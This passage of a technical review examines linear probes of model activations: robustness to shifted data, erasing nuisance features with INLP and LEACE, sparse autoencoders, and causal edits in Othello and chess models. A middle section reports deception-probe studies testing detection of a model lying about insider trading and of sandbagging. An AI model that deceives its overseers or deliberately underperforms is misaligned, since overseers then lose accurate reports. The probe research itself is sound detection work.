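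These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty strength using accuracy on shifted data. That choice can't explain the largest gains, since all four strengths they tried beat ordinary training by more than 50 points on the book reviews with the same amount of label noise. The gains are more doubtful for the correlation in which a hidden cause influenced both the label and the inserted word. There, ordinary training beat IRM in every setting of the search for a penalty strength, but lost to it on all three datasets in the main results.

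Earlier tests of IRM on text had mixed results. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study of reasoning about pairs of sentences, in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres. It helped more when the researchers built environments in which a known bias varied.

There seem to be no published tests of Group DRO or IRM on probes for world states such as board positions. Othello would suit both methods. Group DRO's groups could be defined by a disc's current owner and the player who placed it, and IRM's environments could be sets of games that differ in how often these are the same player.

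### Choosing a layer and penalty

All these methods leave the researcher with choices, and the data used to make those choices can matter as much as the method. In the two-coordinate example, suppose someone chooses the probe with the highest accuracy on a development set. If the nuisance agrees with the target in 90% of that set, they will choose unpenalised logistic regression. At 80%, they will choose the difference of means, which has 88.7% accuracy against 87.8% for logistic regression. At 50%, they will choose the probe that uses h₁ alone.

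Cross-validation within one dataset tests probes on data with the same correlations as their training data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tuned its logistic regression penalty this way and found that truth directions from different tasks were nearly unrelated. This method selects the best penalty for each task, but a different penalty might have transferred better across tasks.

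Choosing with the final test data is worse, because it understates the drop the test should measure. In their main results, Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer for each writing style using the same held-out questions they reported scores on. When they chose a single layer using only textbook questions, the average drop rose from 0.095 to 0.160.

A better approach is to choose settings on a domain that is in neither the training data nor the final test. The Othello data recipe already includes a suitable check, which trains the probe on random games and tests it on expert games, then does the reverse. A researcher can run this check for every combination of layer, fitting method and penalty, rate each combination by the lower of its two scores, and choose the one rated highest, to avoid settings that transfer well in only one direction. The researcher then refits the probe on both sources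 with those settings, using means and standard deviations from the same data for any standardising, and tests it once on the third source.

The development scores shouldn't replace the final score, because the best of 64 candidates' scores is likely to be partly luck. At each of eight layers, the candidates are logistic regression with six different penalties and one version each of the other two standard methods. Anyone who changes the settings after seeing the final score needs a new test domain.

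Choosing layers with one fitting method can also favour that method. Ying and colleagues compared logistic regression, the difference of means and LDA on Llama-3.3-70B, using average transfer between types of truth, such as facts about the world and facts about fiction. They compared the methods on five layers they had shortlisted using logistic regression. Logistic regression transferred best, but the other methods might have done better on other layers. Searching every layer with every method avoids this bias.

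The selected probes transferred well between the types of truth used to select them, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, which were not used in the selection. A probe trained on all the domains together worked well on every one, including sycophantic lies. So a linear direction that covered every domain did exist, but finding it required more varied training data.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes that detect the intent behind a text, leaving out each of 29 datasets in turn. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.918 on the omitted dataset, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. The ranking of probe types also changed between datasets, so a type chosen on a single development domain may not be the best choice for another.

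## Can unwanted features be removed before fitting the probe?

Besides balancing the data or changing the fitting method, researchers can edit the activations before fitting the probe, so that it is less likely to rely on a nuisance feature. They can erase a nuisance feature they have labelled, keep only the directions that seem likely to transfer, or re-express each activation as a list of simpler features.

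### Erasure by repeated projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It has three steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the nuisance from the activations.
2. Remove the classifier's direction w from every activation: h′ = h − w(w · h) / ‖w‖²
3. Fit a new classifier to the edited activations, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing.

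After step 2, w · h′ is zero for every input, so the old classifier can no longer predict the nuisance. A new classifier can usually still predict it from other directions, so the method repeats. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, 35 rounds lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%.

Most of those rounds may have been unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) got comparable results from a single projection along the difference between the class means, and that projection disturbed the other information in the vectors less.

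INLP also has a more serious problem, which is that the nuisance classifier is itself a probe and can use the target to predict the nuisance. In the earlier two-coordinate example, h₁ is the target T plus noise, h₂ is the nuisance N, and T and N agree in 90% of the training data. The first round removes h₂ and leaves h₁, which is what the researcher wants. But h₁ still predicts N with 77% accuracy, because T usually equals N. The second round therefore removes h₁, including the target.

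Stopping INLP early isn't a reliable solution. Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to a text classifier that ignored the nuisance, using data in which target and nuisance agreed 80% of the time. By the time the classifier's accuracy started to fall, the projections had mixed the two features, so changing only the nuisance shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

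### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replace the repeated fitting with a formula. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are enough because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss is at least as large as it would be if each activation were replaced by its class mean. If the means are equal, the classifier would then give the same output for every example, so a constant guess of that output does at least as well.

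LEACE makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. For a nuisance with two values, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here μ is the mean activation, Σ is the covariance of all the activations, and δ is the difference between the two nuisance classes' means. The fraction estimates how much of the nuisance h contains, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ from h. After the subtraction, the difference between the class means is δ − δ = 0. Once fitted, the formula can be applied to new inputs without nuisance labels.

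LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. It removed 17 dimensions to erase information about 18 parts of speech from a layer of the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

LEACE can also preserve more of an overlapping target than an ordinary projection. Suppose the earlier activation Tu + 2Nv has u = (1, 0), v = (0.6, 0.8), and unrelated T and N. Projecting out v leaves T(0.64, −0.48), which shortens the target's vector from length 1 to 0.8. When noise is low, LEACE estimates N almost perfectly, subtracts 2Nv, and leaves Tu at full length.

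Whether this helps depends on how the researcher fits the probe. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that two projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions after an unpenalised refit, because the probe can use larger weights to undo any shrinkage. A penalty discourages larger weights, so the predictions can differ. Their method, SPLICE, removes the unwanted feature while preserving the covariance between the activations and the target. With penalised classifiers, it was more accurate than LEACE when the target and the unwanted feature were strongly correlated.

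### Erasing a nuisance that predicts the target

Correlation between target and nuisance causes a problem that no choice of projection can fix. In the two-coordinate example, T averages 0.8 when N is 1 and −0.8 when N is −1, so δ points along (0.8, 1). LEACE reads N from h₂, subtracts N(0.8, 1), and leaves only one informative coordinate:

h₁ − 0.8N = T − 0.8N + ε

The target's contribution shrinks to 0.2T when N agrees with T and grows to 1.8T when they disagree. The table shows the accuracy of a probe fitted after each kind of erasure.

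| Activations | Agree 90% (training) | Agree 50% | Agree 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.0% | 72.1% | 51.3% |
| INLP, one round | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| INLP, two rounds | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LEACE | 61.8% | 77.2% | 92.6% |
| Erasure within each target class | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The probe fitted after LEACE still depends on the nuisance, but in the opposite direction. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a probe's score after erasure averaged m when T is 1 and −m when T is −1, regardless of N. If T and N agree in 90% of examples, the score would average 0.8m when N is 1 and −0.8m when N is −1. LEACE makes those two averages equal, so m must be zero and the average score is the same for both values of T. The same argument applies to SPLICE.

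He et al. instead equalise the nuisance means within each target class. In the example, this removes N and keeps h₁. Klein's erased probes used the same idea. He et al. tested their version on a vision model's activations for chest X-rays. The target was a collapsed lung, and the nuisance was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A linear probe for the target had an AUROC of 0.907 on the original activations, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after within-class erasure. After LEACE, collapsed lungs were harder to detect if the patient had a tube, the same reversal as in the example.

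Within-class erasure needs examples of every combination of target and nuisance. The X-ray data for fitting the eraser had only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions precisely. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, within-class erasure clearly reduced the damage to the target only in the third of pairs whose attributes were most strongly correlated.

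Another option is to balance target and nuisance before fitting LEACE. In the example, δ then points along h₂ alone, so LEACE also keeps h₁. This should work whenever the network encodes the nuisance in the same direction in both target classes.

Sometimes an unwanted feature can't be separated from the one the probe is meant to read. A disc in an Othello corner never flips, so the player who placed it always owns it. Erasing who placed the disc would also erase who owns it. Within-class erasure would have no contrasting examples to learn from, because corner discs with the same owner were all placed by the same player.

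### What remains after erasure

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only on the data used to fit the eraser. On new photographs of faces, He and colleagues found that linear classifiers could predict an erased attribute with an average AUROC of about 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the vision model, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. INLP has the same limit. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a network with one hidden layer still identified gender with 85.0% accuracy.

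A nonlinear trace of a nuisance feature matters less when fitting a linear probe than when erasing a feature to test whether the network uses it, because the network's later layers are nonlinear and could still use the trace.

Refitting even a linear classifier after erasure can restore some of the bias that erasure removed. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, then used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. They measured the typical gap between how often the classifier correctly identified a profession for men and for women. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the edited activations. The refitted figure is more relevant here because researchers fit the probe after erasure.

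### Selecting directions that transfer

Someone must identify and label an unwanted feature before it can be erased. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) instead asked which directions to keep. They trained deception probes on 231 role-playing replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them in other settings. In one, the model acted as a trader and could lie about having used insider information. Another tested for sandbagging, where the model deliberately does badly on some tasks.

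They first found the principal components of the training activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They kept the first 100 and trained probes on different subsets, always fitting the weights to the role-playing data.

Yoo and Skapars searched for the best subset of components using labelled examples from the test domain. Starting with no components, they refitted the probe with each remaining component added in turn, kept the one that raised the test-domain AUROC most, and repeated this until no addition raised it by more than 0.001. They ran the search on four-fifths of the test-domain examples at a time and scored the result on the rest. The search selected about 15 components on average for the trading test and 14 for sandbagging.

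Yoo and Skapars also selected components without using any test-domain data. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-playing replies with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

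| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by GPT-5-mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by the search | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The judge closed 78% of the gap between the full activations and the search on the trading test, but only 25% on sandbagging. The search uses labels from the domain it is tested on, so its score is an upper bound rather than an estimate of performance in an unfamiliar domain. A third test was uninformative because the full activations already scored 0.874.

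Using fewer components doesn't by itself explain the judge's gains, since the 19 highest-variance components did much worse on both tests in the table. Random sets of 19 would have been another useful control. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily also transferred no better than the full activations. GPT-5-mini gave one of these components a score of 3 because the component mostly detected explicit denials such as "No". A component that the search chose in both tests distinguished denying or deflecting from giving details, a distinction that seems more likely to apply in other settings.

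These results all come from one layer of one model and one training dataset, and they concern deception rather than world states. The search also has limited practical use, because someone with enough labelled examples from the new domain could train a probe on them directly. Training directly on sandbagging examples, with the same 100 components, gave an AUROC of 0.869. The search is more useful for showing that the role-playing data could have produced a much better probe.

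### Sparse autoencoders

Principal components have to be perpendicular, and there can't be more of them than the activation has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder avoids both limits. It is a small network that turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, give the standard training objective:

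‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, and the second term penalises the total strength of the features. Training uses no labels. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses only a few of these features. Ideally, the target and the nuisance would be separate features, so a researcher could read their descriptions and drop the nuisance.

The objective also gives the autoencoder a reason to leave weak features out. Suppose a feature contributes s times a unit vector to h, and no other feature overlaps with it. Representing it with strength z leaves a squared error of (s − z)² and costs λz, so the best choice is

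z = max(0, s − λ/2)

A feature weaker than λ/2 therefore disappears, although a linear probe trained with labels might still find it. Board states may also be difficult because a description with one feature per disc isn't very sparse. After 30 moves of Othello, there are 34 discs on the board, and the penalty may lead the autoencoder to combine squares or skip some.

### Evidence from language models

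Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse probes on 113 classification datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. They selected the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression. They then tested whether adding sparse probes to a set of candidate probes improved results when the final probe was chosen by validation score. Adding them slightly lowered the average test score when balanced data were plentiful, and gave no meaningful improvement when training data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced.

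Logistic regression on the ordinary activations also generally did better under distribution shift. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to fix this by having a language model rank eight features by relevance and dropping those that seemed spurious. On two tasks, keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

Relevant features could be too narrow, which was the larger problem. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Removing other features can't fix a probe that depends on this one.

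Readable autoencoder features can still help find a nuisance that nobody has labelled. On a dataset of human and AI-written text, one feature separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mostly to punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues then found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They found the same thing by running an ordinary logistic regression probe on other text and looking at which tokens scored highest, so the autoencoder was convenient but not essential.

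### Evidence from board games

Autoencoders are hard to judge on ordinary text because nobody has a complete list of the features they should find. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) therefore used models trained on chess and Othello, where a good autoencoder should find features such as "there is a knight on F3". Its new training method, p-annealing, improved scores on measures based on these board features and on older measures that don't use board labels. But better autoencoders don't necessarily make much better probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs, including p-annealing, for probing a language model, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

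Du and colleagues trained autoencoders on an eight-layer Othello model with ten random seeds. For each seed, they took the top 50 features that could identify a square's state with an AUROC above 0.7. At the first layer, these features mostly concerned corners and edges, and central squares became more prominent in later layers. Du and colleagues conclude that autoencoders give more robust insights than linear probes. However, they compared heat maps of different quantities rather than accuracy on the same task, and 0.7 is a low threshold. Their linear probes classified individual squares well, so the first-layer result may instead mean that the autoencoders' strongest features missed much of the centre.

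Du and colleagues also looked for features that track stable discs, which can't flip for the rest of the game. These features appeared mostly in layers 2 to 4 and varied between seeds, so one autoencoder can miss a feature that another finds. The labelling rule they describe counts an edge disc as stable if it is next to a stable disc, without mentioning colour. This can mislabel discs. If Black holds A1, White holds B1 and C1 is empty, the rule counts B1 as stable, but Black can flip it by playing C1. They suggest that the features may detect arrangements of edges and corners that often go with stability.

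The evidence on real-world geography isn't encouraging either. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which autoencoder features separated geographic facts less well than the language model's own neurons did.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in what a researcher must already have.

| Method | What it needs | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| INLP or LEACE | Nuisance labels | Target and nuisance are nearly unrelated in the fitting data |
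| Within-class erasure | Target and nuisance labels, and every combination | Target and nuisance are strongly correlated |
| Component search | Labelled examples from the new domain | Checking whether the training data could support a better probe |
| Component selection by a judge | Components that a judge can interpret | The nuisance is unknown |
| Sparse probe | A trained autoencoder with readable features | Looking for unlabelled nuisances |

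For board probes, erasure is probably the easiest method to try, because a program can label unwanted features such as the move number or who placed a disc. The researcher should fit the eraser on training games only, then compare probes with and without erasure on games from a source reserved for development. Selecting components by description would be harder, because lists of moves are hard to interpret by eye. A program could instead measure how strongly each component tracks known properties of the board and the game.

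## Does an accurate probe show that the model uses the representation?

No, high accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the model's output may not depend on it. Interventions show that Othello models use their board representations. The evidence on chess models conflicts, and in language and vision models, a probe's accuracy can be a poor predictor of whether the information it reads affects the output.

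### Early evidence from language

A network may encode a property that its task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with networks that judge how two sentences relate. The researchers built training sets in which one property (verb tense, subject number or object number) didn't help with the task. Probes recovered that property about as well from networks trained on these sets as from networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data. This was true even when the networks learned their word embeddings from scratch, so leftover information from pretrained embeddings can't be the whole explanation.

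The researchers also trained networks on strings of letters and probed for whether a string contained the letter c. In one version, c appeared at random and was irrelevant to the task, but probes still detected it well above chance. Ordinary training does little to remove information that doesn't hurt a network's performance.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased properties such as part of speech from the activations of an already trained BERT, passed the edited activations to the layer that predicts words, and measured how much the predictions changed. High probe accuracy on a property did not mean that word prediction depended on that property.

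These studies show that a probe's accuracy alone can't establish whether the model uses the representation. But they don't show that networks generally leave decodable information unused, so each representation needs its own test.

### Editing the Othello board

Suppose Black opens on C5, which turns the disc on D5 black. White can legally reply on C4, C6 or E6. A researcher then edits the network's activations so that a probe reads D5 as white. On the edited board, C6 is illegal because there is no longer a black disc on D5 to trap. B5, D3 and F5 become legal because each would trap a black disc between itself and D5. A network that works out legal moves from the board should now predict B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. No legal game reaches this board, so the network can't have memorised the answer.

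Li and colleagues made the first edits of this kind, using their nonlinear probe. They changed the activation x in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x

Here B′ is the edited board, L is the cross-entropy loss and α is the step size. The update resembles training the probe, but it changes the activation and keeps the probe's weights fixed. They edited the activation at the latest move, after layer 4 and every later layer. Editing only one layer is unlikely to work, because later layers also take in information that still reflects the original board. In one example, the probe's output returned to the original colour one layer after the edit, and the new colour lasted only after they repeated the edit at later layers.

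Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a much simpler edit was enough:

x′ = x + αp

where p is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. They also had to edit several layers. They suggest that the network still uses information written by earlier layers, or that later layers partly repair the change.

Both groups scored an edit by comparing the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves. The error is the number of moves wrongly included plus the number wrongly left out. Because both lists have N moves, each wrong inclusion comes with an omission, so a wrong list has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of edits produced exactly the right list.

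| Edit | Average errors, no edit | Average errors, edited | Minimum share exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 | 94% |
| Gradient steps, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 | 97% |
| Added vector, change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Added vector, erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Added vector, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 | 94% |
| Subtracted "flipped" vector | 1.69 | 0.49 | 76% |

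The edits in the last row used the probe for discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting the probe's direction should undo one flip, and it usually did. Baldwin (2024) independently rebuilt the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also reports near-perfect edits.

These results are strong evidence of causal use because the scoring requires a specific outcome. Merely damaging the activations would rarely produce the exact list of legal moves for a board the network had never encountered.

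Li and colleagues also measured which squares matter for a prediction by editing each square in turn and recording how much the probability of the top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it predicts strategic moves.

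The edits don't show that every prediction depends on the board alone. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg compared the layer where probes first read the whole board correctly with the layer where the network's output map first gave the right legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. A simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal. Yet edits still worked in the second half of the game. The network may first estimate the legal moves by a simpler method, then refine that estimate in later layers using the board.

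### Editing a chess position

Karvonen deleted pieces instead of changing their owner. He found a piece that the chess model was about to move, such as a white pawn on C2, and subtracted the probe's "my pawn" direction for that square without changing the transcript. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked them against the real board and the board without the piece.

| Model | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece deleted |
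|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The rise from about 41% to 92% is weaker evidence than it looks. Without the edit, most illegal moves were moves of the deleted piece. An edit that only stopped the model from moving that piece could have produced much of the gain without changing the rest of its play.

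After the edit, 14.6% of the larger model's moves were illegal on the real board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the edited one. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only with the piece removed, such as moving a queen from D3 to C2, where the white pawn still stands on the real board. The model was evidently using the empty square. The edit also made the probe's readings of the other pawns less clear.

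Karvonen tested player skill in a similar way, by adding a "high skill" vector at every token. He had the models play the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, from positions reached by 20 random moves. Adding the vector raised the larger model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, adding it raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it lowered the win rate to 11.9%. Damage to the activations could explain worse play much more easily than better play. Karvonen suggests that the model treats random openings as a sign of weak players and predicts weak moves to match.

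### How can a "bag of heuristics" contain a board?

Edits show that the Othello model uses its board representation, but they don't show how it gets from the board to a move. To find out how, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a small decision tree to each MLP neuron to predict its activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

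Many of the rules describe one way for a move to be legal. One such rule might be "B5 is empty, C5 is yours and D5 is mine". In the earlier example, changing D5 from "yours" to "mine" would activate a neuron with this rule, which would help explain why the model then predicts B5 as a move.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect moves as their rules predict. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make it legal and switched off the neurons for one of them. If the rules are right, this should lower the move's probability when that pattern makes it legal, but not when only the other pattern does. Outside the central sixteen squares, the probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases with the matching pattern and 7.9% with the other. The neurons clearly help the network predict moves that their own patterns make legal. But most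 of these moves kept more than a tenth of their probability, so the network must have other ways of predicting them.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis, proposes that the network computes the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. One neuron in an early layer responds when the latest move was A4 and B4 and C4 hold discs. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often correct, because a move to A4 may have trapped those discs. But A4 can also be legal because of discs in another direction, and then other rules have to outweigh this one. The analysis doesn't rule out that the network also has a more general algorithm.

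A network can have a world model and compute it with a bag of heuristics. Probes and edits test what information the network stores and whether its output depends on that information, while the heuristics describe how the network computes it. Rules in the earlier layers write the board into the residual stream, and rules in layers 5 and 6 use the board to find legal moves. An edit between the two stages changes the input to the later rules, so the predicted moves change even though neither stage has a general method.

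The architecture also favours this arrangement. A network with eight layers can't update the board one move at a time through a game of up to 60 moves, so it has to combine information from many moves in parallel. Some of this happens in attention rather than in neurons with local rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes attention copying the ownership of squares from earlier positions. Local rules could also explain why a network can be accurate on typical games but fail in unusual positions that its rules don't cover.

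### Why the size of an effect isn't enough

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two learned simulators of Atari games. IRIS is a transformer that predicts video frames as sequences of tokens, and DIAMOND generates frames with a diffusion model. For the game Breakout, linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND. They predicted its vertical position less well, with an R² of 0.58 and 0.57. Probes for the paddle and the points total scored nearly perfectly, but so did probes on the raw pixels, so we can infer little about the simulators from those two results.

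Zhang then shifted the activations in layer 5 of IRIS along the probes' directions and used KL divergence to measure how much the predicted token probabilities changed. The correlation between the size of the shift and the size of the change was at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations.

The result doesn't support that conclusion, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift for small shifts in almost any direction that affects the output. Evenly spaced numbers starting at zero already have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions and no check that the predicted ball moved the right way. Zhang ran no such interventions on DIAMOND.

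Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) provide both checks in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. To change the category that a language model assigns to "Paris", they subtracted a direction for "part of France" and added one for "part of Germany". The edit counted as a success only if Germany became more probable than France. On Llama 3.1 8B, edits succeeded in 56% of cases on average across five subject areas, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length.

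Their results also show that accuracy is a poor predictor of whether an edit will work. For categories of living things, directions in Llama 3.2 3B identified the right category 90% of the time, and edits succeeded 65% of the time. In Qwen3 14B, the directions were right 80% of the time, but edits succeeded only 12% of the time. Across the four models tested, directions for research topics identified the right topic 53% to 69% of the time, but edits using them succeeded only 12% to 19% of the time.

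### Chess models that seem to ignore the probed board

The strongest evidence against causal use in a board game comes from Balogh and Jelasity. They trained 24 chess models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Two of the objectives were to predict the next token and to predict the whole distribution of legal continuations. The other two were the same objectives with a board probe's loss added. Balogh and Jelasity then tested the link between the probed board and the model's moves in three ways.

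In one test, White attacked the probe by always choosing the legal move that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the model picks its moves using the board representation that the probe reads, moves that cause large probe errors should also lead to illegal replies. The table shows the results for the model trained to predict next tokens in 10 million random games. A failure is either an illegal move or a false prediction that the game has ended.

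| White's moves | All failures | Illegal moves only |
|---|---|---|
| The model's preferred legal moves | 17.2% | 6.0% |
| Random legal moves | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Moves that most mislead the board probe | 54.1% | 13.4% |
| Moves that make an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% | 44.5% |

Balogh and Jelasity point out that for some of their models, misleading the probe caused fewer failures than playing the model's own preferred moves, and conclude that the causal link is weak. For the model in the table, it caused more failures than the preferred moves but fewer than random play. However, misleading the probe caused more illegal moves than random play did in 11 of the 12 models trained on random games, even though the attacked games were shorter on average. This suggests that the attack worked better than the combined figures indicate, but it doesn't prove that the misread board caused the illegal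 moves, since an unusual position could confuse the probe and the model separately.

They also checked how many of the illegal moves from these attacks would have been legal on the board that the probe read. According to the caption of their results, the share was between 2% and 58%. (The main text describes the ratio the other way round, but only the caption's version fits the paper's conclusion.) The highest shares came from models trained on 500,000 games. For the model in the table, the share was 14%, so a wrong board could explain only about one illegal move in seven. The rest were illegal even on the probe's board.

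In the remaining test, Balogh and Jelasity compared gradients at the last layer. They calculated which change in the activation would most affect the probe's loss and which would most affect the next-token loss. The average cosine distance between these directions was between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means perpendicular. They conclude that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the activation.

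### Could the models have used the board earlier?

The gradient result describes the end of the network, where the board may no longer be needed. In the toy game on five squares, suppose an early layer computes the colours of the discs, and a later layer counts them and writes the winner in a separate direction. At the last layer, the output depends only on the winner direction. The activation may still encode the board, but in directions perpendicular to that one, so a gradient test there finds no connection. Changing the colours at the early layer could still change the forecast.

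The same applies to chess models. After the last layer, the model does little more than map the activation linearly to token scores. Working out which moves are legal takes nonlinear steps, so a model that uses its representation of the board must do most of that work earlier. Computation at later tokens also doesn't use the last layer's output, because attention takes its input from earlier layers.

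Perpendicular gradients are also expected by default, because the cosine between two random directions in a 768-dimensional space is typically only about 0.04 in magnitude. The lack of overlap is therefore only weak evidence that the two tasks don't share a representation, although a large overlap would have been good evidence that they do.

The probes fitted after training were right on 82% to 97% of squares, but many squares are empty. On squares where there was a piece or the probe predicted one, accuracy was only 56% to 93%. The labels also recorded each piece's absolute colour, which may not be the form the model uses.

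The comparison between the model's moves and the probed board is harder to dismiss. If the model relied on an accurate board and applied the rules correctly, it wouldn't make moves that were illegal on that board. The better models may therefore represent the position accurately but apply faulty rules to it, or they may rely partly on something other than the board. Faulty rules would fit an imperfect bag of heuristics.

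Karvonen's edits suggest that some chess models do use their representation of the board. He trained on the same collection of Lichess games as Balogh and Jelasity's largest human dataset, but his models were smaller and read moves one character at a time. Repeating his edits at the middle layers of the 24 models would show whether the studies disagree because they used different models or because they tested different layers.

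### Training the probe and network together

If a model uses its board representation to make predictions, training it to encode the board more clearly might improve them. Balogh and Jelasity tried this by adding a linear probe's loss to the training objective. On their three largest datasets, the probe reached at least 99.99% accuracy, but the models performed about the same as before. With 10 million random games, the added loss changed the share of legal moves on test games from 99.86% to 99.85%, and the share of games in which the strongest attack succeeded from 97.2% to 97.6%.

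Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, reports much better results for the game Flappy Bird. A recurrent network received distance measurements from the bird's surroundings and predicted the next ones. The training objective was

L = prediction loss + λ × probe's squared error

The probe's targets included the bird's height, vertical speed and angle. Raising λ from 0 to 64 lowered the prediction loss on both training and test data by about as much as doubling the network's size.

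Zahorodnii also cut the network off from the game and fed it its own predictions instead. While the bird was flying from one pair of pipes to the next, errors grew more slowly in the networks trained with a probe. Training with a probe didn't help while the bird was passing through a pair, perhaps because the game is less predictable then.

The two studies attached their probes at different points. A recurrent network uses its hidden state for every later prediction, so a clearer record of the bird's speed can help at the next step. The chess probe read the last layer, where a clearer representation of the board comes too late to help choose a move. A joint probe at a middle layer would be a fairer comparison.

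The chess models also had less room to improve, because they already encoded most of the board and nearly always made legal moves on ordinary games. The Flappy Bird result doesn't prove that the model uses the representation either, because the extra loss also made training more stable, which may explain some of the improvement. With the extra loss, 62.5% of the larger networks finished training without diverging, compared with 10% of those trained without a probe.

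### Partial and mismatched use

A probe's direction can affect the output even when the parts the probe weights most heavily have little effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer factual questions falsely with "True" or "False" and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features.

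They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although chance would give fewer than one. They then removed different sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
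| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

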